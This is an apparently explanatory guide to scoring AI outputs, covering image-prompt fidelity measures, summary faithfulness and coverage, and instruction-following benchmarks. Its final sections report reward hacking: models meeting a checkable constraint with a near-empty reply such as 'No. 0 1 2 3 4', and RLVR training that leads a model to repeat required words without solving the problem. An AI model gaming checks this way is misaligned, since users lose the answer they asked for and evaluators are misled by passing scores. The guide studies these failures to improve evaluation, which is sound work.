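The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms the picture gets right. The geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the picture gets all of them right, because one very low probability lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. For the prompt "three red apples", with probabilities of 0.95 for apples, 0.90 for red and 0.10 for three, the arithmetic mean is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.44.

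Kamath and colleagues compared the measures by how often each one scores a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. With Qwen3-VL as the judge for all three, TIFA reached 91.6%, VQAScore 92.4% and the geometric mean of Soft-TIFA 94.5%. Soft-TIFA also lost less accuracy on pictures from generators newer than its judge, perhaps because small questions depend less on a picture's overall look.

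The geometric mean is a good way to rank pictures, but it isn't the percentage of prompts that a system gets right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it was 44.6, while people found all atoms correct in only 31.0% of pictures. The formula explains part of this gap. If the judge gives nine atoms a probability of 1 and the tenth a probability of 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79, even though the picture has failed.

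Scores per atom and per prompt can differ widely for the same system. With expanded prompts, people judged that Qwen-Image got 85.3% of atoms right, but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of that difference arises because a whole prompt counts as right only if every atom is right. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of success, a picture would get everything right about 62% of the time with three atoms and 20% with ten. The average over the benchmark would be 38%. A company could truthfully advertise either score, so an evaluator should report both.

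Templates guarantee that the questions cover the prompt, but real users don't write prompts from templates. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) built a system that turns a prompt into a fixed list of checks, then edits or regenerates the picture until it passes. On GenEval 2, this raised the arithmetic mean from 79.1 to 90.3 and the geometric mean from 34.2 to 71.5. On 600 more natural prompts from *UniGenBench++*, the average share of requirements met rose only from 81.1% to 83.3%, which was not statistically significant. In a blinded comparison on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, people saw no significant improvement in how well the pictures matched the prompts.

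One reason may be that the lists of checks were less complete for natural prompts. When Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol audit the lists, it rated 97.6% of those for GenEval 2 as covering everything in the prompt, compared with 73.5% of those for DrawBench. A large gain on templated prompts is therefore a reason to test natural ones, but doesn't replace testing them.

### Longer prompts and the ceiling

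DPG-Bench, from 2024, moved to denser prompts of about 70 words and scored images with questions in the style of Davidsonian Scene Graph. It was hard for image generators at the time. Ban and colleagues have since tested eleven leading systems on it, all of which scored between 0.89 and 0.97. The same systems scored between 0.52 and 0.86 on *Arena-T2I Hard*.

Eight of the eleven systems score between 0.954 and 0.970 on DPG-Bench, too close to separate with any confidence. On *Arena-T2I Hard*, the same eight range from 0.680 to 0.855. Google's Imagen 4 Ultra is fourth on DPG-Bench and eighth on *Arena-T2I Hard*. The difference comes from the prompts and their questions, not from an outdated judge, since Gemini 3 Flash judged both tests. Ban and colleagues picked the *Arena-T2I Hard* prompts from real user requests that specify many objects, attributes, counts and spatial relations. These prompts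 average about 430 words and 30 questions each.

Even the best system, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, misses more than four requirements in a typical 30-question prompt. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so this result doesn't estimate how often the system fails ordinary users. Measuring that would require a random sample of everyday requests.

Length alone doesn't seem to make the prompts in *Arena-T2I Hard* difficult. They are long because they ask for more, whereas a longer description can help a generator if it clarifies the same scene. *UniGenBench++* has 600 prompts, each with short and long versions in English and Chinese. When Wang and colleagues compared identical requirements across the two lengths, systems scored about 5 points higher with the long English versions, and the difference in Chinese was too small to distinguish from zero.

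Wang and colleagues sort their requirements into ten categories, such as style, action, grammar and text in the picture, and average the category scores. The category scores show where a test no longer distinguishes between systems. The best system overall, which they list as GPT-4o-1.5, scores 95.7 out of 100. Ten leading systems all passed 46% of the individual checks every time, so those checks don't affect their ranking. Their style scores span only 4.4 points, while their scores for text in the picture span 56.1 and those for logical reasoning 28.6. A comparison of two strong systems should concentrate on the categories where their scores still differ.

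Changing the language of the prompt can shift a model's score by more than the gap between competing models. Imagen 4 Ultra scored 91.7 on the short English prompts and 83.1 on their Chinese versions, while the open model Z-Image scored 78.1 in English and 81.7 in Chinese. An English test would mislead an evaluator whose users write in Chinese.

Checklists of this length are affordable with current judges. Ban and colleagues found that sending all the questions about a picture in one call gave the same answers as asking them separately 93.8% of the time, and was slightly more accurate. Some groups also train smaller judges to imitate larger ones. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 300,000 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments, and Marjit and colleagues trained models small enough to run on modest hardware on 250,000 examples from a much larger Qwen model. These smaller judges are cheaper to run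 and won't change without notice, as a commercial model can, but they are likely to repeat the larger models' mistakes.

Marjit and colleagues trained models that score both prompt alignment and image quality. They criticize older measures partly because these can give attractive pictures disproportionately low scores. That may be a fault in a measure of overall quality, but it is often correct in a measure of fidelity. If the prompt asks for three apples, a beautiful picture of two should score lower than a plain picture of three.

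### Making the judge mark its evidence

Some requirements are hard to check at a glance. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 prompts that call for things like 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, or a compass needle that points toward the setting sun. A judge model is often wrong when it answers "Are there 23 dice?" just by looking at the image.

Their scoring therefore has several stages:

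1. The judge answers a few easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their tops are visible. Any failure gives the picture a zero.
2. For each hard question, the system draws marks on the picture, such as a box around every die or a line that extends the compass needle.
3. The judge checks whether each mark is in the right place, and the system redraws those that are not.
4. An ordinary program counts the boxes, adds the numbers or tests whether the line meets the sun.

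Hu and colleagues call this *grounding*, because the final answer has to rest on something located in the picture. They tested it on 117 hard questions, using the majority answer from three people as the reference. The judge alone matched the majority on 80 questions (68.4%), and with grounding it matched on 107 (91.5%), a far larger gain than chance would explain. On a wider set of 365 easy and hard questions, the full procedure matched people's answers 95.3% of the time.

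The judge that Wang and colleagues use for *UniGenBench++* ranks systems much as people do. It has to give a written reason for each decision, but it doesn't have to draw boxes around the objects it counts. Boxes would let anyone check the count, which matters because a written reason can repeat a miscount.

Grounding takes an average of 59.5 judge calls per picture, or nearly 48,000 for one system on the full set. It can also fail, such as when objects overlap or are very small, and Hu and colleagues then drop the task from that system's score. Weaker systems lose more tasks this way, with a correlation of −0.92 between failure rate and score. If the dropped pictures are mostly bad ones, dropping them inflates weak systems' scores, so a fair report would give the share of dropped tasks next to the score.

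The models that follow prompts most closely don't always make the best-looking pictures. Hu and colleagues report a strict score, the percentage of scored tasks on which a picture passes every hard question. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing code for a web page, scored 40.5. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the highest-scoring image generator, scored 23.9, and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. The order was reversed when GPT-4.1 rated the pictures' aesthetics out of 10. GPT-Image-2.5 received 5.51, Nano Banana Pro 5.08 and GPT-6 Astra 4.61.

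Many of the generators' failures come from not working out what to draw. GPT-Image-2.5's strict score more than doubled, to 33.0, when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. A low score on prompts like these is therefore weak evidence that a system ignores instructions it has understood.

### Style that nobody requested

Every measure so far starts from the prompt, so none of them will notice if a system bathes all its pictures in golden light. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* addresses this with a *habit probe*, a second, fixed list of questions that has nothing to do with any particular prompt. A judge model looks at each picture and answers whether

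- warm, golden sunset light illuminates the scene;
- cold, blue, overcast light illuminates it;
- the background is a plain, uniform color with no scenery;
- the picture looks like a vintage film photograph, with faded colors and visible grain.

The habit rate is the judge's average probability of "yes" for one question across all the pictures. The evaluator compares it with the same system's rate before the change under study rather than with zero, because 13.4% of the pictures from the unmodified Qwen-Image-2512 had cold, overcast light.

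The paper tested the probe by deliberately training a habit into image generators. The generators learned from a critic, a model that finds mistakes in a picture and writes a better prompt. The experimenters told the critic to mention sunset light in every rewrite. With one common training method, the share of sunset pictures from Qwen-Image-2512 rose from 1.4% to 98.6%, while its Soft-TIFA geometric mean score rose from 31.8 to 37.6. Someone who looked only at this fidelity score would have reported an improvement and missed the sunset light in almost every picture.

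A critic's habits also spread to the generator without being planted. With an ordinary critic, the same kind of training cut the share of plain backgrounds from another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from 62.2% to about 50%, as the critic's invented scenery appeared in its images. The paper's own method, which is designed to prevent this, raised the share to 76.2%. The paper treats that as a success, and it does mean less invented scenery, but the 14-point shift toward plain backgrounds is also a style change that no user requested.

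A second judge model rescored 12,000 of the pictures. Its yes/no answers matched the first judge's on 98.4% of them for sunset light and 93.7% for plain backgrounds, so a quirk of one judge is an unlikely explanation. Two models can still make the same mistakes, so a small human check would be worthwhile.

The probe detects only the habits on its list. To build this list, an evaluator could look through a few dozen pictures from the changed system and write down whatever recurs. The evaluator could then count how often each habit appears in pictures from new prompts, leaving out prompts that ask for that style. With 400 pictures from each version, a rise from 2% to 5% would be a little over two standard errors, so moderate habits are detectable without a very large sample.

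### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends mostly on how much the prompt asks for and how precisely. The evaluator should test whichever measure they choose on a sample of pictures from the newest system in the comparison.

| Prompt or purpose | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rough sorting of many pictures by subject | CLIPScore | Unreliable on counts and on which attribute belongs to which object |
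| Comparison with results from 2023 and 2024 | GenEval, with human checks | Scores recent systems far too low |
| Picking the best of many candidates for a short prompt | VQAScore with a recent judge | Doesn't show which requirement failed |
| Short prompts about objects, counts, attributes and positions | GenEval 2 with Soft-TIFA | Gains may not carry over to natural prompts |
| A profile of strengths across skills, in English or Chinese | *UniGenBench++* | Leading systems are near the ceiling in several categories |
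| Long, detailed requests from real users | A checklist with dependencies, as in *Arena-T2I Hard* | Scores depend on who wrote the list and who judged |
| Exact quantities, sums, angles and alignments | Grounded checks, as in *GenOlympiad* | About 60 judge calls per picture, and some tasks drop out |
| Unrequested lighting, scenery or finish | A habit probe, next to one of the above | Finds only the habits on its list |

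## Scoring a summary against its source and its instructions

A summary has to match two texts: the source it condenses and the instructions for condensing it. The instructions may set a length, a focus or an audience, or forbid facts from outside the source. Suppose a report on a drug trial reads:

> Over 12 weeks, 240 adults with migraine took either the drug or a dummy pill. Headache days fell from nine a month to five on the drug, and from nine to seven on the dummy pill. Nausea affected 18% of people on the drug and 6% on the dummy pill.

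A clinic asks for a summary in plain language, in at most 40 words, that mentions side effects. It gets two answers:

- Summary A: "In a 12-week trial of 240 adults with migraine, headache days fell from nine a month to five on the drug and to seven on a dummy pill."
- Summary B: "People on the drug went from nine headache days a month to five. Some felt sick, but the nausea passed within a week."

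| | Claims the source supports | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Summary B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Summary A leaves out the nausea, while Summary B mentions it but invents the recovery. Many patients would probably prefer B, which is friendlier and more reassuring.

If the clinic had also forbidden outside facts, B's invention would break a requirement too, and each summary would meet three of the four requirements. The tied scores would not show that one system omitted something and the other made something up, so an evaluator should report the two scores separately.

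Instructions can be much more demanding than the clinic's. A prompt in *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) specifies an exact number of words, a topic, a speaker to focus on, a share of words to keep verbatim and a level of detail. A program can count the words and compare the wording with the source, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether the summary stays on the topic.

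### Checking claims one at a time

The usual test of source faithfulness has three steps:

1. Split the summary into claims that each state one fact.
2. Test whether the source *entails* each claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim.
3. Compute the supported share:

source faithfulness = supported claims / all claims.

*Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to summaries of chat conversations and checks the claims with a small model trained to detect unsupported statements. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "It also caused nausea" should become "The drug also caused nausea" before the check.

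Long sources make the second step harder. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) note in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* that early checkers often did poorly when given a whole document and a whole summary at once. Later checkers split the source into segments and combine the results. Splitting can cause errors when a claim draws on two distant passages, neither of which entails it alone.

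The supported share also depends on how many other claims the summary makes. Summary B scores 0.67 because one of its three claims is invented. If it had seven more claims, all correct, it would score 0.90, but the patient would still read that the nausea passes within a week. So it helps to report the number of unsupported claims as well as the share.

Ye and colleagues describe question-answering checks, in which a program picks out key phrases in the summary and writes a question about each one. A model answers the questions from the source, and the program compares its answers with the summary. For Summary B, "within a week" might produce the question "How soon did the nausea pass?", which the model can't answer from the trial report. These checks show which detail failed, but they need several models and are expensive to run. Like the claim check, they also miss anything the summary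 leaves out, because all their questions come from what it contains.

### Checking for what is missing

A summary containing only "The trial included 240 adults" would score perfectly on source faithfulness. Omissions can also mislead without making any claim false. Summary B correctly reports a fall from nine headache days to five, but leaves out that people on the dummy pill improved by two days. A reader could easily think the drug prevents four headache days a month, when the difference from the dummy pill was only two.

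To measure *coverage*, an evaluator starts from the facts the summary should contain. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), a judge model receives a prompt with a summary and a list of key facts. For each fact, the judge must decide whether a reader could infer it from the summary and cite the line that conveys it. Coverage is the share of key facts that the summary conveys. To measure fidelity, the evaluator should take the list from the request, because a general list of the source's main points might omit the side effects.

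Listing what a summary should contain is harder when the request implies an audience. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vaccine paper, where a researcher may need the methods and statistics while a family doctor needs the contraindications. For their *persona recall* measure, a language model lists what a given reader needs from the source, and the score is how much of that list the summary covers. Their *persona precision* measure is the share of the summary's content relevant to that reader.

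To test these and many other measures, Cachola and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked questions from their own work. The volunteers compared 420 pairs of summaries written to answer those questions. The researchers then calculated how well each measure agreed with the volunteers, using Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. No measure scored above 0.17, and the two persona measures scored between −0.15 and −0.09. In a separate test, the researchers added up to five sentences from unrelated documents to each summary, which should have lowered the scores. Both judge models tended to rate the padded summaries as more informative.

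The judges were Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Prometheus 7B, so a current model might do better. The volunteers may also have chosen some summaries for their style. But Cachola and colleagues point out that a model's guess about what a reader needs may differ from what the reader needs, and a better judge wouldn't necessarily solve that problem. Where possible, the evaluator should have a real member of the audience approve the list before anyone sees the summaries.

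### What preferences reveal about accuracy

Researchers have often asked people which summary they preferred. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) showed that these preferences could also be used to train a summarizer, through a reward model and reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), people preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time. That win rate measured appeal, and it can't show on its own whether people checked the summaries against the posts.

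Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, investigated which errors affect people's ratings of overall quality. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. False statements and misrepresentations of the input lowered it much less, even though misrepresenting the input makes a text unfaithful to its source.

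In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, without telling the crowd workers who rated the outputs. They then compared the workers' error marks with their own careful marks on 300 of the examples. The workers missed factual errors and misrepresentations of the input, and missed more of them in assertive text. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but this doesn't establish causation, since better answers may also sound more confident.

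A preference for one summary over another is therefore weak evidence that the preferred summary is more accurate. Asking the same raters directly about accuracy only partly helps, because a text's tone affects those answers too. The claim-by-claim check should reduce this problem, since raters compare each claim with the source without seeing the confident prose around it.

### Human and model summaries in 2026

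In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) found that people preferred language models' summaries to human ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Their five datasets pair human-written summaries with Chinese web novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

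For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers saw the source with one human and five model summaries in random order, without being told that any summary was written by a human. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six. Only 167 of 787 applicants had passed the entry test, which required their ratings to track an expert's.

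Human summaries won between 66% and 90% of their comparisons with the models' summaries. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT and Claude on coherence.

Liu and colleagues also tried other prompts on 120 of the sources. The table shows how often human summaries beat the models' summaries on each dimension.

| Instructions to the models | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
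|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions (main experiment) | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| One sentence asking for a summary | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| List the key claims first, then write | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Write a draft, then correct it | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Better prompting narrowed the human lead on content but didn't remove it. When the five models ranked the summaries, they also favored the human ones, which won 70% to 95% of comparisons. These figures exclude each model's verdicts on its own work to limit judge bias. On the scientific papers, the human lead in informativeness grew with length, from 0.18 points for the shortest third to 0.54 for the longest third.

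The models might have seen the published human summaries during training. To test whether this affected the results, Liu and colleagues had 81 people write 120 new summaries without AI tools. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, and the researchers conclude that the main experiment underestimates the human advantage. Another plausible explanation is that the new summaries followed the instructions better, because their writers received the same detailed instructions as the models and the writers of the published summaries did not.

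### Why earlier studies favored the models

Liu and colleagues blame the reversal on asking raters for one overall preference, which lets fluent writing make up for missing content. Their figures fit this explanation. In the table's row for the main experiment, a rater who cared only about coherence would have preferred the models 58% of the time, and one who cared only about informativeness would have preferred the humans 71% of the time. Progress in language models can't explain the reversal, because better models should have done better against humans.

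Rating each dimension before ranking probably changes the ranking. A worker who has just scored six summaries on informativeness and faithfulness has had to look for missing and false content, and is likely to give it more weight. The ranking then reflects quality better, but is less useful for predicting what people would choose unprompted. Liu and colleagues didn't have a second group rank the summaries without rating them first, so we can't tell how much of the human lead comes from the procedure.

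Other differences may also matter. The workers had to pass a demanding test, and the human summaries may have been better than those in older datasets. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on news in which models' summaries roughly matched those by professional freelancers. To learn both what readers like and what a summary gets right, an evaluator should use separate groups of raters and ask only one group to rate the dimensions.

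### Checking against the source alone

Liu and colleagues also ran claim-by-claim checks with four published methods. A claim passed if either the source or a web search supported it. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on average. They then turned off the web search so that only the source counted.

| Source material | Human summaries | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
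| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| Scientific papers | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| News articles | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Conference talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| EU laws | 0.850 | 0.787 |

With the web search off, all five models scored higher than the humans on scientific papers. The human summaries are news stories for general readers, and their writers often add background that is true but absent from the paper. The human score recovered when the web search was back on.

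The right check depends on the request. The instructions for scientific papers invited short explanations of technical terms, so an accurate definition shouldn't count against a summary. Those for the other four datasets forbade outside information, so the source-only check suits them better.

Checking claims with a web search can also miss real mistakes. If the clinic's summary said that the drug works in teenagers, and a different trial had found this, the search would support the claim even though the trial being summarized included only adults. A careful evaluator would therefore label each claim as supported by the source, true but from elsewhere, or neither, and decide from the request whether claims from elsewhere are acceptable.

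The differences between systems are more informative than the absolute scores, because some of the recorded failures are probably the checkers' errors. The checkers marked 15% of the claims in the human summaries of EU laws as unsupported by the source, but those summaries are official, and a true rate that high seems unlikely.

Still, models make small mistakes that a casual reader would miss. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract for the team's own unpublished paper and found eight errors, at least one from each model. Claude wrote that there were eight linguistic measures, but the paper has seven. GPT wrote that Claude came closest to the human summaries, but in the paper it was GPT.

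### Training summarizers to be consistent

Training a summarizer to avoid unsupported claims may not make it more popular if readers overlook those claims. Ye and colleagues trained four models using two imperfect metrics that take little compute, one based on similarity to the source and one on entailment. Each model wrote two similar summaries of a document, and the pair entered the training data only if one summary scored higher on both metrics. This filter removed 27% to 37% of pairs. Ye and colleagues then used direct preference optimization, which made the higher-scoring summaries more likely and the others less likely without a separate reward model.

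They measured the effect with AlignScore, a different automatic measure of consistency with the source, on a scale of 0 to 100. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare the new summaries with those the same models wrote before this training, on 500 documents from each dataset. It judged overall quality, including informativeness and readability.

| Model | News: change in AlignScore | News: judge prefers new summary | Reddit: change in AlignScore | Reddit: judge prefers new summary |
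|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | +24.7 | 51.4% | +9.3 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | +16.1 | 44.2% | +4.2 | 46.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | +2.6 | 42.0% | +2.1 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | +0.7 | 39.0% | +1.8 | 40.8% |

Consistency improved in all eight cases, but the judge preferred the new summaries in only one. When Ye and colleagues asked the judge for reasons, they found that its preferred summaries contained "excessive details", while the new ones were more abstract and left out details that might have been wrong.

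In the table, the models that gained the most consistency lost the least appeal on both datasets, which suggests the relationship is more complicated than a simple trade-off. The judge may have rewarded consistency where there was a lot to gain and otherwise responded mostly to the missing detail. Ye and colleagues didn't measure coverage, so we don't know whether the discarded details were padding or things a reader needed.

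They also tested three models trained on people's overall preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. These models scored 1.2 to 11.8 points lower on AlignScore than the baseline versions, yet the judge preferred their summaries to the consistency-trained ones 57% to 61% of the time. Preference training seems to have crowded out faithfulness to the source, although the evidence is an automatic score and no human checked the claims.

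Mei and colleagues got a better result by rewarding several qualities at once. They first trained Qwen3 to match reference summaries in wording, meaning and length. In another version, they added a reward from a model that scored coverage, correct inference, faithfulness and conciseness, with 40% of the weight on coverage and 20% on faithfulness. With Qwen3's reasoning mode on, the share of supported claims rose from 0.69 to 0.84, and a reward model's preference score rose from 0.49 to 0.67. This suggests that a summarizer can become more faithful without becoming less appealing, at least when the training also rewards it for including what matters. However, the preference score also came from a model, so it doesn't establish that people would like the summaries more.

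### When a judge's score is worse than its activations

Some errors in these scores may arise at the last step, when the judge turns its reading of a summary into a number. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before it gave its rating. A sparse autoencoder broke these down into simpler features, a few dozen of which tracked experts' ratings.

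Haldar and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts the experts' rating from those features. They fitted it on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320. The table gives agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
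| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own score did in seven of eight cases, though the gains on relevance were small and could be noise. The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency. Consistency is the criterion closest to source faithfulness, so the evidence is mixed on the criterion that matters most here. The fluency scores were worse than chance, perhaps partly because the rating instructions penalized formatting problems and all the summaries were in lowercase.

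The comparison favors the probes somewhat, because they learned from expert ratings and the judges did not. Haldar and colleagues checked this by fitting a second probe to the judge's output alone. It did better than the raw score but worse than the probe on the activations. The training and test data also share articles and summarizers, which may have helped the probes. The experiment doesn't show that a judge uses these features when it produces its score.

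Haldar and colleagues offer the probes as a way to diagnose a judge, not as a replacement for its scores. If a judge agrees poorly with experts but a probe on its activations agrees well, the evaluator has reason to change the rating instructions or recalibrate the scores before looking for a stronger model. The diagnosis requires expert ratings and access to the judge's internals, so it works only with open models.

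## Scoring an assistant's answer on its constraints and its task

A request to a chat assistant often combines a *task*, which is what the user wants written or answered, with *constraints* on the form of the answer, such as its length, layout or required words. For the goldfish poem, the task is to write a short poem about a goldfish, and the constraint is that every sentence starts with g. For the clinic's trial summary, "three sentences" is a constraint, but "mention the side effects" is part of the task because it determines what the summary has to tell the patient.

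"Constraint" often has a broader meaning in published tests than it does here. In some of them, "Chinese" in "recommend five Chinese films" is a constraint. Here it is part of the task because it determines which films to recommend, not how to present them.

### Constraints that a program can check

Programs can check many constraints without a judge model. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of constraint, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. In one prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the answer in fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words but doesn't check that the answer names John Gamgee, so an answer within the limit that names the wrong person would pass.

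Exact checks can also fail good answers. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the assistant puts that line in bold, a simple text comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program tries eight versions of the reply, with and without its first line, its last line and its formatting marks, and passes the reply if any version passes. This allows a reply that opens with "Sure, here it is:" to pass, but it can also pass a reply that is too long, because cutting a line shortens it.

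In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts under strict scoring. By June 2026, the score-tracking site LLM Stats listed Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, at 95.0%. IFEval scores are now of little use for telling which of two good systems is better.

Models had also learned IFEval's particular constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which adds constraints of 58 new kinds to 300 prompts from real users' chats. One is "Include exactly {N} numbers in the response", where N is set for each prompt. A program counts the numbers in the reply and compares the total with N.

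GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench when it came out. In mid-2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.3 first, at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, notes that scores cluster by model family and that the ranking differs from Artificial Analysis's general index. Following constraints seems to be a partly separate skill, which a company can train for or neglect.

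### Rubrics for everything else

Many requirements are beyond a simple program. Rubric tests turn them into yes/no questions for a judge model, much like the checklists for pictures. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, had experts write 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. In one conversation, the user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. The rubric has seven questions, including these:

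- Are the hikes in order of time, from shortest to longest?
- Does each time have the form "Xhrs Xmins"?
- Are the trail names in bold, italic and underlined type?
- Have two trails from the previous answer made way for new ones?

The expert who checked one reply answered no to the question about type, because the names were only in bold, and yes to the other six, so the reply's checklist score is 6/7, or 0.86. *AdvancedIF* gives it zero, because a reply must meet every criterion to count. By that standard, the best models in the paper were GPT-5 with 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%. The rubric covers part of the task, since an empty reply would fail it. But it doesn't cover whether the trails exist or the times are right, and He and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that test factual knowledge.

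Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, made requests harder one step at a time. They start with "Why can I see the moon during the day?", then ask for a table with columns for reasons and explanations, then limit each explanation to 20 words. Up to five requirements accumulate this way. The judge model sees every version of the request, which helps it pick out what each step added. For m requests with n added requirements each, s_ij is 1 if the answer to request i meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't. *FollowBench* reports two rates:

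hard satisfaction rate = (1/m) Σ_i Π_j s_ij

soft satisfaction rate = (1/(mn)) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij.

The hard rate is the share of answers that meet every added requirement, and the soft rate is the share of added requirements met. If an answer about the moon is in a table as required but one explanation exceeds the word limit at 26 words, it scores zero toward the hard rate and one half toward the soft rate. The judge checks only the added requirements, so a table of short but false explanations would satisfy both requirements.

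ComplexBench, from *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), has 1,150 requests whose requirements can depend on one another. A user might want an email translated if it is in French and summarized otherwise. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts ComplexBench with IFEval, whose constraints only add up. In ComplexBench, they can also form chains, branches or nested combinations. ComplexBench's scoring accounts for these dependencies and combines program checks with a judge.

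| Test | Sample check | Could an answer pass without doing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Fewer than 487 words | Yes |
| IFBench | Exactly N numbers | Yes |
| *FollowBench* | At most 20 words per explanation | Yes, if the added requirements concern only form |
| *AdvancedIF* | Hikes in order of time | Not if it is empty, but possibly if it is false |
| ComplexBench | Questions about usefulness and factual accuracy | Less easily, because some questions cover the task |

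### Passing the check without answering

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured what a constraint score can miss. They gave leading models each IFBench task twice, once alone and once with the constraint. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each reply did the task from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

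When given one task without any added constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the task also required the answer to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating fell to 2.00. IFBench counts this reply as a success because it meets the constraint.

The other models in this comparison also did the tasks well without a constraint, and all of them did worse when one was added. Those with the highest constraint scores tended to decline the most. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis and several companies' technical reports judge instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone. Someone who chooses a model by that score could end up with one that readily gives a worse answer to satisfy a constraint.

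Some of the loss comes from the constraint itself. The judges rate each reply against the task alone, on qualities that include depth and creativity, so a good two-sentence answer may lose points for being short even though the user asked for that. Because of those qualities, the rating also partly measures appeal. A list of questions about the task would measure fidelity more cleanly, though "0 1 2 3 4" would almost certainly fail that test too.

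### Training on constraints alone

A program that checks constraints can also replace the reward model in training, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward then depends only on whether the answer meets the constraints, not on whether it does the task.

Pyatkin and colleagues gave a model trained this way a math problem about a flower shop's profits, with constraints that included a minimum length and several required words. The model repeated the required words over and over in bold instead of solving the problem.

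Yoon and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and on Tülu 3 8B. They trained each of these five setups on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints, using either the program's reward alone or their own corrected reward. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers. The table gives averages on IFBench.

| | Prompts with constraints met | Answer quality (1–10) |
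|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Corrected reward | 34.64% | 4.59 |

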